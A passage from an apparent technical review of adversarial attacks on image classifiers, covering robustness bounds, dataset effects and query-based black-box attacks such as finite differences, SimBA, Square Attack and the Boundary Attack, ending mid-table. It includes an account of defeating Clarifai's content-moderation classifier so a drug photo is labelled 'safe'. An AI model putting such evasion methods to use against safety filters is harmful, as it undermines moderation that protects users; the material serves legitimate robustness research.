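The method was applied to 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset, the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. With an L∞ budget, the lower bound on error under attack is zero for MNIST until the budget reaches 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. For CIFAR-10, it is zero up to about 0.2. At ordinary budgets, errors under attack therefore come from the classifiers and not from overlap between these sets of images.

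The L2 results also show that an attacker needs a much larger budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Some of this difference must come from image size, since a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values and L2 distances add up over all of them. But with actual networks, adversarial training stopped working at a smaller L2 budget on CIFAR-10 (about 1.5) than on MNIST (about 3.8).

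*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding et al., 2023) extends the method to more than two classes. Checking pairs of images is no longer enough, because the attacker may be able to make three images of different classes identical. Suppose three such images are equally common. If the attacker can make any two of them identical, but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier can be right only a third of the time.

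On real datasets, these larger groups hardly affect the bound at ordinary budgets. Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four in CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 3, but including them did not change the bound. The gap between the bound and the error rates of actual networks was larger than in earlier work with two classes. For CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 60% at a budget where the bound was close to zero.

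Both papers calculate the bound for a fixed set of images, and a classifier could reach that bound by memorising the images. A bound of zero therefore doesn't mean that a classifier can learn to resist attacks on new images.

### When the best attack is a fixed shift

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal also solved the problem exactly for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In this model, the best attack shifts every image of a class in the same way and needs no queries.

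If the pixels are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, the best L∞ attack is almost the class-mean attack. It moves each pixel towards the other class's mean by $\varepsilon$, but stops at the midpoint if that is closer. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is then

$$Q\left(\sqrt{\sum_i \max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0)^2}\right)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$. The attack completely erases any pixel difference with $|\mu_i|$ below $\varepsilon$. If the pixels are correlated, the best attack is still a fixed shift, but it generally points in a different direction from the class means.

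The formula shows that how the difference is spread over the pixels matters for every classifier, not only for a nearest-mean classifier. With 784 pixels and $\mu_i = 0.1$ for each, the lowest possible error rate is 0.26% without an attack, 8.1% with an attack budget of 0.05, and 50% with a budget of 0.1. If a single pixel holds the whole difference, with $\mu_i = 2.8$, the rate without an attack is still 0.26%, but a budget of 0.1 raises it only to 0.35%.

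*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives further bounds that depend on the high-dimensional geometry of each class. Like the Gaussian result, these bounds apply to the best possible classifier, so they can't explain why trained networks do so much worse.

### How much training data there is

One possible explanation is that robust classification takes more data to learn. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested this by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They used the same architectures and the same L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. They made proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets, so that every network had the same amount of computation.

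Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, so the outputs never change by more than the input does in L2 distance. This makes it possible to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a given image's label. Each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images with a correct and provably stable label by about five percentage points. They found a similar pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-100, although the gain is smaller when there is very little data or accuracy is already near its maximum.

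This is causal evidence, because only the number of images changed. But it applies to networks designed to resist attacks, and an ordinary network might not become more robust with more data. Size alone can't explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have similar numbers of training images. A classifier probably needs far more images on CIFAR-10 to reach the same robustness.

To see why, Prach and Lampert looked at where the information that identifies a class lies in CIFAR-10. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on images that retained only some of these directions.

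| Directions kept (out of 3,072) | Share of the variation | Test accuracy of a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

A standard network can reach about 85% accuracy from details that make up 2% of the variation between images. An attacker can overwrite these details with a small perturbation, so a robust network has to rely on stronger features, which are harder to learn from. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 directions and those after the 512th, a standard network still reached 86% accuracy, but a robust one reached only 35%.

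This may be another reason the class-mean attack fails on CIFAR-10. If the class means differ mainly in broad colour and brightness, the attack probably changes the directions with the most variation, and a standard network doesn't need most of these. A gradient attack doesn't depend on the class means and finds the faint details easily.

Prach and Lampert also constructed an artificial dataset for which learning a robust classifier takes an extreme amount of data. Each example has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One extra coordinate contains a tiny number whose sign gives the label. A standard classifier can rely on that sign alone, but an attacker can set the number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of any other.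 With $n$ training examples and at least $64n$ combinations, the training set covers at most one combination in 64, and the classifier can only guess the labels of the rest. Its accuracy under attack is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

### The number of pixels, and why random noise is weak

More pixels give the attacker more values to change. They also make a well-chosen direction much better than a random one.

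In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the normal to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, a random perturbation therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as one along the normal to reach it. This factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 390 for a typical ImageNet photograph. A shorter random perturbation succeeds only if its direction is unusually well aligned with the normal.

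Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the probability of such a draw falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They also measured the effect by trying 2,000 random perturbations on every test image for which a gradient-based attack could fool the classifier. These perturbations were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful one they had found. For the three smaller datasets, they used a separate network for each pair of classes, and the figures are medians over those networks. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

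| Dataset | Values per image | Fooled by a gradient attack | Of these, fooled by noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

An image counts as fooled by noise if even one of the 2,000 attempts changes its label, so the success rate of a single random perturbation is far lower than these figures. A network can therefore look stable when its developer tests it with noise and still fail against almost any deliberate attack. Sutton and colleagues also found that adding noise during training did little to protect CIFAR-10 networks and made them much less accurate.

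The flat-boundary model is only a rough guide. It predicts that noise 10 times as long as the gradient attack's perturbation should almost never fool a CIFAR-10 network, even in 2,000 attempts, but such noise fooled the network on 41% of the vulnerable images. Either the boundaries curve around the images or the gradient attack often missed the shortest perturbation. Either could also help explain why noise fooled the residual networks of 2017 more often than the class means did. That noise changed every pixel value by 8 out of 255 and was probably many times longer than the smallest successful perturbation.

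The comparison between datasets is correlational. ImageNet has the most values per image and the weakest response to noise, but it also has 1,000 classes and different networks. A higher dimension also doesn't necessarily make an attack easier. Suppose we quadruple an image's dimension by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones. A classifier that averages each block and then works as before is exactly as robust to an L∞ attack, since the attack can't move the average by more than $\varepsilon$. Extra pixels help the attacker only if the effects of many small changes to them add up in the classifier's output.

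### The dimension of the data itself

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all arrangements, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The surface's number of dimensions is the data's intrinsic dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that vulnerability depends on the codimension, which is the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension.

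The codimension of a surface is the number of independent directions that leave it at right angles. It is 1 for a sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room, but may be in the hundreds for the surface on which a dataset's images lie. Training images all lie on this surface, so they provide little information about how to label points just off it. A network can therefore label every realistic image correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to the surface.

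MNIST has some of this structure by design, because the frame around each digit adds 384 pixels that are mostly black and hold little information. An attacker can still brighten these pixels. The class-mean attack does not change those that are black in every image, but a gradient attack may change them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that the shape of the data can prevent a classifier from resisting every kind of attack equally well. In their example, one class lies on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere around it. Under an L2 limit, the safest boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. Under an L∞ limit, the safest boundary has a different shape and in places comes much closer to the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, its closest point is at an L2 distance of about 0.1 from the inner sphere, compared with 1 for the halfway sphere. A network that resists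 L∞ attacks may therefore be easy to fool with an L2 attack, even if its training worked perfectly.

The evidence that codimension affects how easily classifiers are attacked is mostly theoretical, with experiments on artificial data and MNIST. To compare real datasets, a researcher would need to estimate their intrinsic dimensions, and even then a correlation between codimension and attack success could have other causes.

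### Changing the images but keeping the classes

The best way to isolate the effect of the dataset is to alter its images without altering what they show. Ding and colleagues did this with MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, and CIFAR-10, whose pixels take a wide range of values. They made each dataset's pixel values more like the other's.

They smoothed MNIST digits by blurring each image and then keeping the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel. This surrounds the strokes with grey. They also made a version with no grey at all by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. For CIFAR-10, they pushed values away from the middle of the range with the formula

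$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Setting $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged. Larger values increase the contrast (at $p = 8$, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83), but people can still recognise the objects.

They trained and tested new networks on each version of a dataset, keeping the architecture and training method the same. Standard networks had similar clean accuracy on all versions, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack varied widely. This accuracy under attack also changed when they adjusted the brightness curve of CIFAR-10 images, as a camera or a change in lighting might.

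The clearest figures come from a separate method that proves an upper limit on the error rate under attack. On MNIST with rounded pixels, the limit was 3.00%, with a clean accuracy of 97.65%. On the original MNIST it was 37.70%, and on CIFAR-10 it was worse still. Both versions of MNIST contain the same digits, so the grey pixels must account for most of the difference between their results.

Rounding helps because a pixel at 0 or 1 stays on the same side of 0.5 after any change smaller than 0.5. If every pixel is 0 or 1, a classifier that rounds its input would undo any L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3, including the class-mean attack. On the original digits, the attacker can still push grey pixels at the edges of strokes across 0.5. On CIFAR-10, many pixels have intermediate values, so rounding offers little protection and destroys much of the picture.

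An artificial example from the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Each image is a list of $d$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether the first number exceeds one half in one dataset, and on whether the average of all the numbers exceeds one half in the other. A perfect classifier exists for both. With a budget of 8/255 and $d = 3{,}072$, an attacker can fool the first dataset's perfect classifier on only 6% of images but the second's on more than 91%, because many tiny changes add up in the average. Apart from a little clipping, the class-mean attack is the best possible attack in both cases, so its success rate would differ greatly between the datasets even though its direction is right in both.

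These experiments show that the distribution of the images causes differences in robustness, but not which feature of the distribution is responsible. Rounding MNIST pixels, for example, removes grey values, increases the distance between classes and, because of clipping, leaves the attacker less room to perturb the images. Ding and colleagues examined the distance between classes and the room for perturbations but found no definitive explanation.

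### Medical images

Medical image classifiers seem easier to attack than classifiers of ordinary photographs. Ma and colleagues, cited in *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found that attacks on medical images succeed with smaller perturbations. They also found that the attacked images are easy to detect, apparently because much of the perturbation falls outside the diseased area.

This comparison is correlational. Medical images and everyday photographs differ in subject, texture, number of classes and often training set size. A plausible explanation is that a medical label can depend on a small detail. Two scans may look almost the same except for a lesion a few pixels wide, whereas a ship and a horse differ nearly everywhere. Medical classes would then be closer together, at least in L2 distance, and a network would have to respond strongly to small changes to separate them. Testing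 this would require training the same network on medical and everyday datasets with the same resolution and the same number of images and classes.

When medical scans show the same part of the body in the same position, class means could be more useful for them than for CIFAR-10. But averaging would still blur away a lesion that appears in a different place in each patient.

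## How do query-based attacks work, and how much more do they achieve?

In the class-mean attack, the attacker guesses one direction for a whole class and never learns whether the guess was good. An attacker who can query the classifier can instead measure a direction for each image. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on the same networks and with the same perturbation budgets as the class-mean attack. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, their best version fooled every normally trained network on every image tested, but it took over 60,000 queries per image. Later attacks need far fewer queries, and some use only the predicted label.

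### Measuring the gradient one pixel at a time

The simplest method is finite differences. Let $g(x)$ be any number that the attacker can work out from the classifier's output for image $x$, such as the true class's probability. To see how $g$ responds to pixel $i$, the attacker submits two copies of the image, one with that pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker, and computes

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + h\,e_i) - g(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

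Here $h$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Doing this for every pixel gives an estimate of the whole gradient. The attacker then uses the signs of its entries as in the white-box fast gradient sign method, reversing them if the goal is to decrease $g$.

Suppose the attacker wants to lower $g$, and measures it as 3.998 with one pixel 0.01 brighter and 4.002 with that pixel 0.01 darker. The slope is $-0.004/0.02 = -0.2$, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With a budget of 0.3, this lowers $g$ by only about 0.06. But if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had slopes of this size, and the slopes stayed the same over the whole step, $g$ would fall by about 47.

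One estimate takes two queries per pixel value, which is 1,568 queries for an MNIST image, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 301,000 for a typical ImageNet photograph. The attacker could avoid almost half of these queries by comparing each brightened copy with the unaltered image, but that estimate is less accurate.

The gradient usually changes over a large step, so a stronger version of the attack takes a small step, measures the gradient again at the new image, and repeats, keeping each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Bhagoji and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, which required 62,720 queries per image, and 10 steps of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, which required 61,440.

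### Why margin loss gives better estimates

The attacker still has to choose $g$. One candidate is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, which the attacker tries to raise. The other is the margin loss, which the attacker tries to lower:

$$m(x) = \phi_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y}\phi_i(x)$$

The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the classifier gives the right label and negative when it gives a wrong one. The attacker can compute it by subtracting the logarithms of the two classes' probabilities.

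Cross-entropy can stall the attack when the classifier is very confident. Suppose only two classes matter and the margin is 20. The true class's probability is then about 0.999999998, which a computer stores as exactly 1 in single precision. Changing one pixel slightly leaves it at 1, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack doesn't change that pixel. The runner-up's probability is about 0.000000002, which single precision stores to roughly seven significant digits. The same small change to the pixel therefore still alters the logarithm of this probability, and so alters the margin loss.

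Bhagoji and colleagues found that changing a single pixel often didn't change the probabilities at all, so with cross-entropy loss they had to use $h = 1$, which on MNIST is the whole range from black to white. With margin loss, $h = 0.01$ was enough. On CIFAR-10, this step is a hundredth of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker who has to upload such files would need larger changes.

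The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent for both losses, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Cross-entropy, one step | Margin loss, one step | Cross-entropy, repeated | Margin loss, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 51.6 | 92.9 | 75.0 | 100 |
| MNIST, Model B | 69.2 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 100 |
| MNIST, Model C | 60.5 | 86.1 | 80.2 | 100 |
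| MNIST, Model D | 95.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-32 | 49.1 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-28-10 | 50.1 | 88.2 | 46.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 80.0 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 100 |

On Resnet-32, the cross-entropy attack's weakness comes mostly from estimating the gradient, not from the loss itself. A white-box step with the exact cross-entropy gradient fooled the network on 82.6% of images, compared with 49.1% for the estimated gradient. With estimated gradients, the perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 217 for cross-entropy and 410 for margin loss, out of a possible 443, so the cross-entropy attack must have left many pixels unchanged. On Model A, even the exact cross-entropy gradient had a success rate of only 69.2%, well below the 92.9% for estimated margin loss. Exact gradients may also round to zero when a network is confident enough.

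The choice of loss made almost no difference to single-step targeted attacks, which succeeded about 30% of the time on Model A with either loss. This fits the explanation above, because a targeted attack with cross-entropy measures the target class's probability, which starts out tiny and so keeps its precision.

A query-based attack can be less effective than the class-mean attack if it uses the wrong loss. The class-mean attack fooled Models B and D more often than a cross-entropy step that used 1,568 queries.

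### The gap between the datasets disappears

With repeated steps and margin loss, the success rate was 100% on all seven networks. At these budgets, querying removes the difference in success rate between MNIST and CIFAR-10 seen with the class-mean attack.

A 100% success rate doesn't show how difficult the attack was. The CIFAR-10 figure also comes from only 100 images, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The perturbation lengths are more informative. They averaged 2.1 on Model A, about 25% of the maximum its budget allowed, and 65.7 on Resnet-32, about 15% of the maximum. By this rough measure, the CIFAR-10 network was easier to fool.

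The targeted version did almost as well. It produced the chosen class on 98.7% to 99.9% of images for the four MNIST networks, all images for the two residual networks, and 95% for the simple CIFAR-10 network.

### Cheaper estimates: groups, random directions and swarms

Most of the more than 60,000 queries per image go into measuring pixels one at a time. *Random grouping* reduces the number of queries by measuring several pixels at once. The attacker divides the pixels at random into groups of $k$, brightens and then darkens each group together, and gives every pixel in the group the same estimated slope, which is the average over the group. With groups of eight, an MNIST image has 98 groups and needs 196 queries.

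Grouping pixels weakens the attack because slopes with opposite signs cancel. If a group contains eight slopes of equal size and random sign, moving its pixels together has, on average, 27% of the effect of moving each pixel the right way. That is still far better than random noise, which achieves about 3.6%. Repeating the attack with new random groups at each step also helps, because a pixel moved the wrong way in one group may be moved the right way in the next.

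*Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA) takes the same idea to its limit by changing every pixel at once, some up and some down, in a random pattern $r$. The attacker queries $x + hr$ and $x - hr$ to see whether $g$ rises or falls along $r$, then takes a small step in the better direction. Each step needs only two queries but achieves very little, because a random pattern is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the attack needs thousands of steps.

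*Particle swarm optimisation* keeps a collection of candidate images, the "swarm", and scores each one by querying the classifier, without estimating a gradient. Each candidate then moves partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the swarm's best so far, with some randomness added.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared all of these on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, against Model A with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Particle swarm optimisation used the class probabilities, which worked better for it, and the others used margin loss.

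| Method | Queries per image | Success rate (%) | Average L2 length | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, one step | 1,568 | 92.9 | 6.1 | 0.088 |
| Random grouping, one step | 196 | 61.5 | 6.0 | 0.011 |
| Finite differences, 40 steps | 62,720 | 100 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Random grouping, repeated | 8,000 | 98.4 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| SPSA | 8,000 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 10,000 | 84.1 | 5.3 | 21.2 |

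Repeated grouping offers the best balance of effectiveness and query count here. It scores 1.6 percentage points lower than full finite differences but uses about an eighth of the queries. Even a single grouped step, which uses 196 queries, beat the class-mean attack on this network by about 17 percentage points.

The ranking of grouping above SPSA is less certain. Their success rates differ by only 17 images in 1,000, and Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA very sensitive to its two step sizes, so better tuning might close the gap. The perturbation lengths differ more clearly, at 1.9 against 3.9. Particle swarm optimisation did much worse on every measure, although the researchers ran it with freely available code and may not have got its best results.

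Grouping also worked on CIFAR-10. Against Resnet-32, a single step with groups of eight used 768 queries and succeeded on 66.8% of images. Repeated steps succeeded on 99% of images and used roughly 8,000 queries.

Bhagoji and colleagues then tried grouping on Clarifai's content-moderation service, where they knew nothing about the training images. Their published example is a photograph of drugs on a table with a spoon and a syringe, which the service labelled "drug" with a confidence of 0.99. After 192 queries, it labelled the altered photograph "safe" with a confidence of 0.96. The budget for changing each pixel was 32 out of 255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget, but the drugs are still plainly visible. A class-mean attack would have been hard here because the attackers had no labelled images like the ones Clarifai used.

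### Networks with adversarial training

Finite differences estimate the same gradient that a white-box attacker would compute, so a defence that masks gradients also spoils the estimate. Against Model A with standard adversarial training, a single margin-loss step succeeded on only 2.8% of images. Adding a little random noise to the image before estimating the gradient raised this to 32.2%, because the gradient was uninformative mainly very close to the original image. Repeated steps, which also move away from the original image, succeeded on 76.5%. They succeeded on 96.4% against the version with ensemble adversarial training, and on 100% against the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks with either kind of training.

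Networks trained with iterative adversarial training held up much better. The best query-based attack fooled the MNIST network on 14.5% of images and the CIFAR-10 network on 55%, though about 21 points of that 55% are images the network misclassifies without any attack. A gap between the datasets therefore reappears on well-defended networks, but here the attack succeeds more often on CIFAR-10, the opposite of the class-mean results.

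### SimBA and Square Attack: keep whatever works

Later score-based attacks mostly dropped the idea of estimating a full gradient before moving. SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is the plainest of them. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as follows:

1. Pick a direction at random from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, and don't use it again. In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel.
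2. Add a small step in that direction, 0.2 in their experiments, and query the classifier. If the true class's probability has gone down, keep the change.
3. Otherwise try subtracting the step instead. If that doesn't help either, discard the direction.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

A finite-difference attack uses all its queries to estimate the slope before moving once, whereas SimBA keeps each useful change as soon as it finds one. SimBA only has to check whether the probability fell, so it doesn't need an accurate slope. On an ImageNet photograph, a step either forward or backward lowered the probability for about 73% of single-pixel directions. Using perpendicular directions also limits the perturbation's size. The steps can't cancel or reinforce one another, so after $T$ kept steps of length $s$ the perturbation has an L2 length of exactly $s\sqrt{T}$. For example, a hundred steps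 of 0.2 give a length of 2.

SimBA changed the label of 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 network had classified correctly. It used an average of 1,665 queries, and its changes to the images had an average L2 length of 3.98. One round of finite differences on such a photograph would take about 180 times as many queries. Against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, SimBA had a 100% success rate and used an average of 322 queries. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's image-labelling service, where success meant removing the top three labels. With 5,000 queries per image, they succeeded on about 70% of 50 images. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so each image cost at most $7.50. The 62,720 queries of full finite differences would have cost $94.

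Square Attack also keeps only the changes that work, but it is designed for an L∞ budget. It starts by moving every pixel value up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, in stripes. At each step, it picks a square patch at a random position, sets the perturbation of each colour channel within the patch to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, and keeps the new patch if it lowers the margin loss. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.

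Using only the two extremes makes sense because the best L∞ perturbation against a linear classifier does the same, so an attacker who tries values in between mostly wastes queries. The squares help because convolutional filters process small patches, so changing neighbouring pixels together is more likely to affect their output than changing scattered ones. Random grouping may therefore be at a disadvantage, because it scatters each group's pixels over the image.

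### Boundary Attack: labels alone

None of these methods works if the classifier returns only a label. A small change to one pixel almost never changes the label, so the attacker would measure a slope of zero. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label. It starts with an image that the classifier already labels wrongly, however different it looks from the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

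For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random static. For a targeted one, it is any image of the target class. Each round then has two parts:

1. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original image unchanged, and check that the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, take a small step straight towards the original, and keep the result if the label is still wrong.

The result is a random walk along the decision boundary that slowly closes in on the original image. The attack adjusts its step sizes along the way. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too large for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It has converged when even tiny steps towards the original image restore the original label.

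The Boundary Attack finds perturbations about as small as those of good white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the median squared change per pixel value was 0.0000056, compared with 0.0000058 for DeepFool, a white-box attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary. But it needs far more queries. Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million per photograph for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over 20 images. Most of these are spent on final refinements to the perturbation. In one targeted example, after around 10,000 queries a person could already see only a cat in the image, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

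Their results also suggest that the CIFAR-10 budget in the 2017 comparison, though smaller than the MNIST budget, was more generous relative to the distance to the decision boundaries. The median squared change on MNIST was 0.0036, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.06 per pixel. The typical change on CIFAR-10 was 0.0024, about 25 times smaller, but the MNIST budget was less than 10 times as large as the CIFAR-10 budget. This comparison is approximate because it uses L2 distances on different networks, and it assumes that the networks of Bhagoji and colleagues were similar. Still, it makes the small budget an even less likely explanation for the class-mean attack's poor results on CIFAR-10.

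Attacks that use only labels have an advantage against some defences. *Defensive distillation* trains a network so that its logits become very large when it is used, which pushes the probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. This saturation, which also spoils cross-entropy estimates, completely defeated the fast gradient sign method. The Boundary Attack doesn't use probabilities, and the median squared change it needed on MNIST rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042, so distillation had hardly moved the boundaries.

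### Where query counts stand

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in *BlackboxBench*, reimplementing 29 query-based attacks published since 2017 and running them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Success rates and query efficiency both improved over that period. The best attack that uses the classifier's scores (MCG) and the best that uses only its labels (CISA) both combine queries with a surrogate model. Among score-based attacks, Square Attack was the strongest that relied on random search, and SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient directly, was the strongest that estimated gradients from queries alone.

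Random search did better than gradient estimation for untargeted label-only attacks under an L∞ limit. Suya and colleagues see a similar pattern across the literature, where random search tends to do better when the budget is fixed, and gradient estimation when the aim is the smallest possible perturbation.

The table shows the query counts that Guo and colleagues listed for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took the Boundary Attack figures from another group's rerun. NES, which is related to SPSA, averages the slopes along many random directions before each step.

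| Attack | Output it reads | Average queries | Success rate (%) | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 100 | 5.98 |
| NES | Scores | 28,174 | 85.4 | 8.27 |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 98.6 | 3.98 |

NIST stated in 2025 that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This is believable for untargeted score-based attacks on undefended networks, since SimBA's median was already 944 in 2019, but it would be misleading for harder cases. For targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues reported that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded almost every time.

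An attack's success also depends on the image and the network. Zheng and colleagues found some ImageNet photographs that every method either failed on or needed a very large number of queries to fool. They plotted the decision boundaries around a selection of these, and the boundaries were far from the photographs. Attacks on two newer networks, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network), generally took more queries and succeeded less often than attacks on a ResNet-50 or the older VGG-19. Few of the headline query counts come from such networks, so those counts probably understate how many queries it takes to attack a current classifier.

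### Why published counts are hard to compare

For the same type of network and dataset, the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries in the original paper and 123,407 in the later table, probably because the two groups stopped at different points. If both papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, the original runs ended with a median L2 perturbation length of about 0.12, roughly a fiftieth of the 5.98 in the later table. Both have a success rate of 100%, but this is uninformative because the attack begins with a misclassified image. A fair comparison of such attacks requires fixing either the perturbation length or the number of queries and reporting the other.

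Which attack performs best can also depend on the norm. SimBA's perturbations are small in L2 because it changes few pixels, but it changes each by 0.2, more than six times an L∞ limit of 8/255. Square Attack obeys the L∞ limit but changes nearly every pixel. Zheng and colleagues tested most attacks under both norms, including attacks designed for only one. This treats the attacks equally but puts some at a disadvantage.

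Giving up early on hard images lowers an attack's average query count when only successes are averaged. Suppose an attack fools 90 images with 500 queries each and 10 harder ones with 10,000 each. Its average is 1,450 queries, with a success rate of 100%. If the attacker stops at 5,000 queries, the average over successes drops to 500 and the success rate to 90%. The attack appears to need about a third as many queries, although it hasn't improved. Including the queries used on the failed images, it takes 1,056 queries per success. Guo and colleagues were aware of this problem and kept their own success rates close to 100%.

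Suya and colleagues are most concerned about comparisons between attackers who know different things. An earlier paper compared its new attack, which used four surrogate models, with Square Attack, which used none. The new attack needed an average of 1,242 queries and Square Attack 2,317, so the new one looked almost twice as efficient. Suya's group then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in a simple way. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100% against 97.7% for the new attack, so most of the new attack's benefit had come from having surrogates.

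Extra information doesn't always make an attack more successful, though. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the highest score, for services that don't return the full list. The adapted version did much better than the previous best attack for this setting, but an attack that used only the predicted label still beat it most of the time. Evaluations of a new attack should therefore also include attacks that use less information.

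Query counts don't include the attacker's own computing time. In the MNIST comparison, particle swarm optimisation used only 25% more queries than repeated grouping but took about 50 times as long. Suya's group recommend reporting running time alongside queries. The number of queries matters more when the victim is a paid service that charges for them, but only time matters to an attacker who has a copy of the classifier locked inside secure hardware and can query it freely.

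Attacks are hard to rank when the test is easy. Zheng and colleagues varied the L∞ budget for score-based attacks. At 32/255, every method except NES fooled the network on all images, while at 1/255, no method fooled it on more than 31%. Requiring a particular label also makes the test harder. On the same ResNet-50, SimBA's average query count rose from 1,665 to 7,899 when the attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class.

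## How much does the choice of target class matter to a query-based attack?

A query-based attack doesn't need a target class if any wrong label will do, and reaching a particular one can take many more queries. On ImageNet, SimBA took almost five times as many queries to reach a randomly drawn target as to reach any wrong label. But even when any wrong label counts as success, aiming for a target that suits the image can make an attack succeed more often than having no target.

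The class-mean attack chooses its target without querying the classifier, so it pushes every image of a class towards the class with the nearest mean. An attacker with query access can find the runner-up class for each image with one query, by submitting the unaltered image and reading its scores. If a photograph of a dog scores 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.10 for horse, the runner-up is cat, but for another photograph of a dog it may be horse.

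### How an attack drifts between wrong classes

SimBA keeps any change that lowers the true class's probability, whichever wrong class gains from it. The attack may therefore raise one wrong class's probability for a while and then another's, which wastes some of the queries it spent on the first. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this *class drift* in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. Square Attack can drift too if the attacker replaces its usual margin loss with cross-entropy, which also depends only on the true class's probability.

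In this made-up example with three classes, the attacker is considering three possible changes to a picture of a dog:

| | Dog (true class) | Cat | Horse | Predicted label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Dog | 0.22 |
| Change A | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | Dog | 0.37 |
| Change B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.07 | Cat | −0.02 |
| Change C | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 | Dog | 0.09 |

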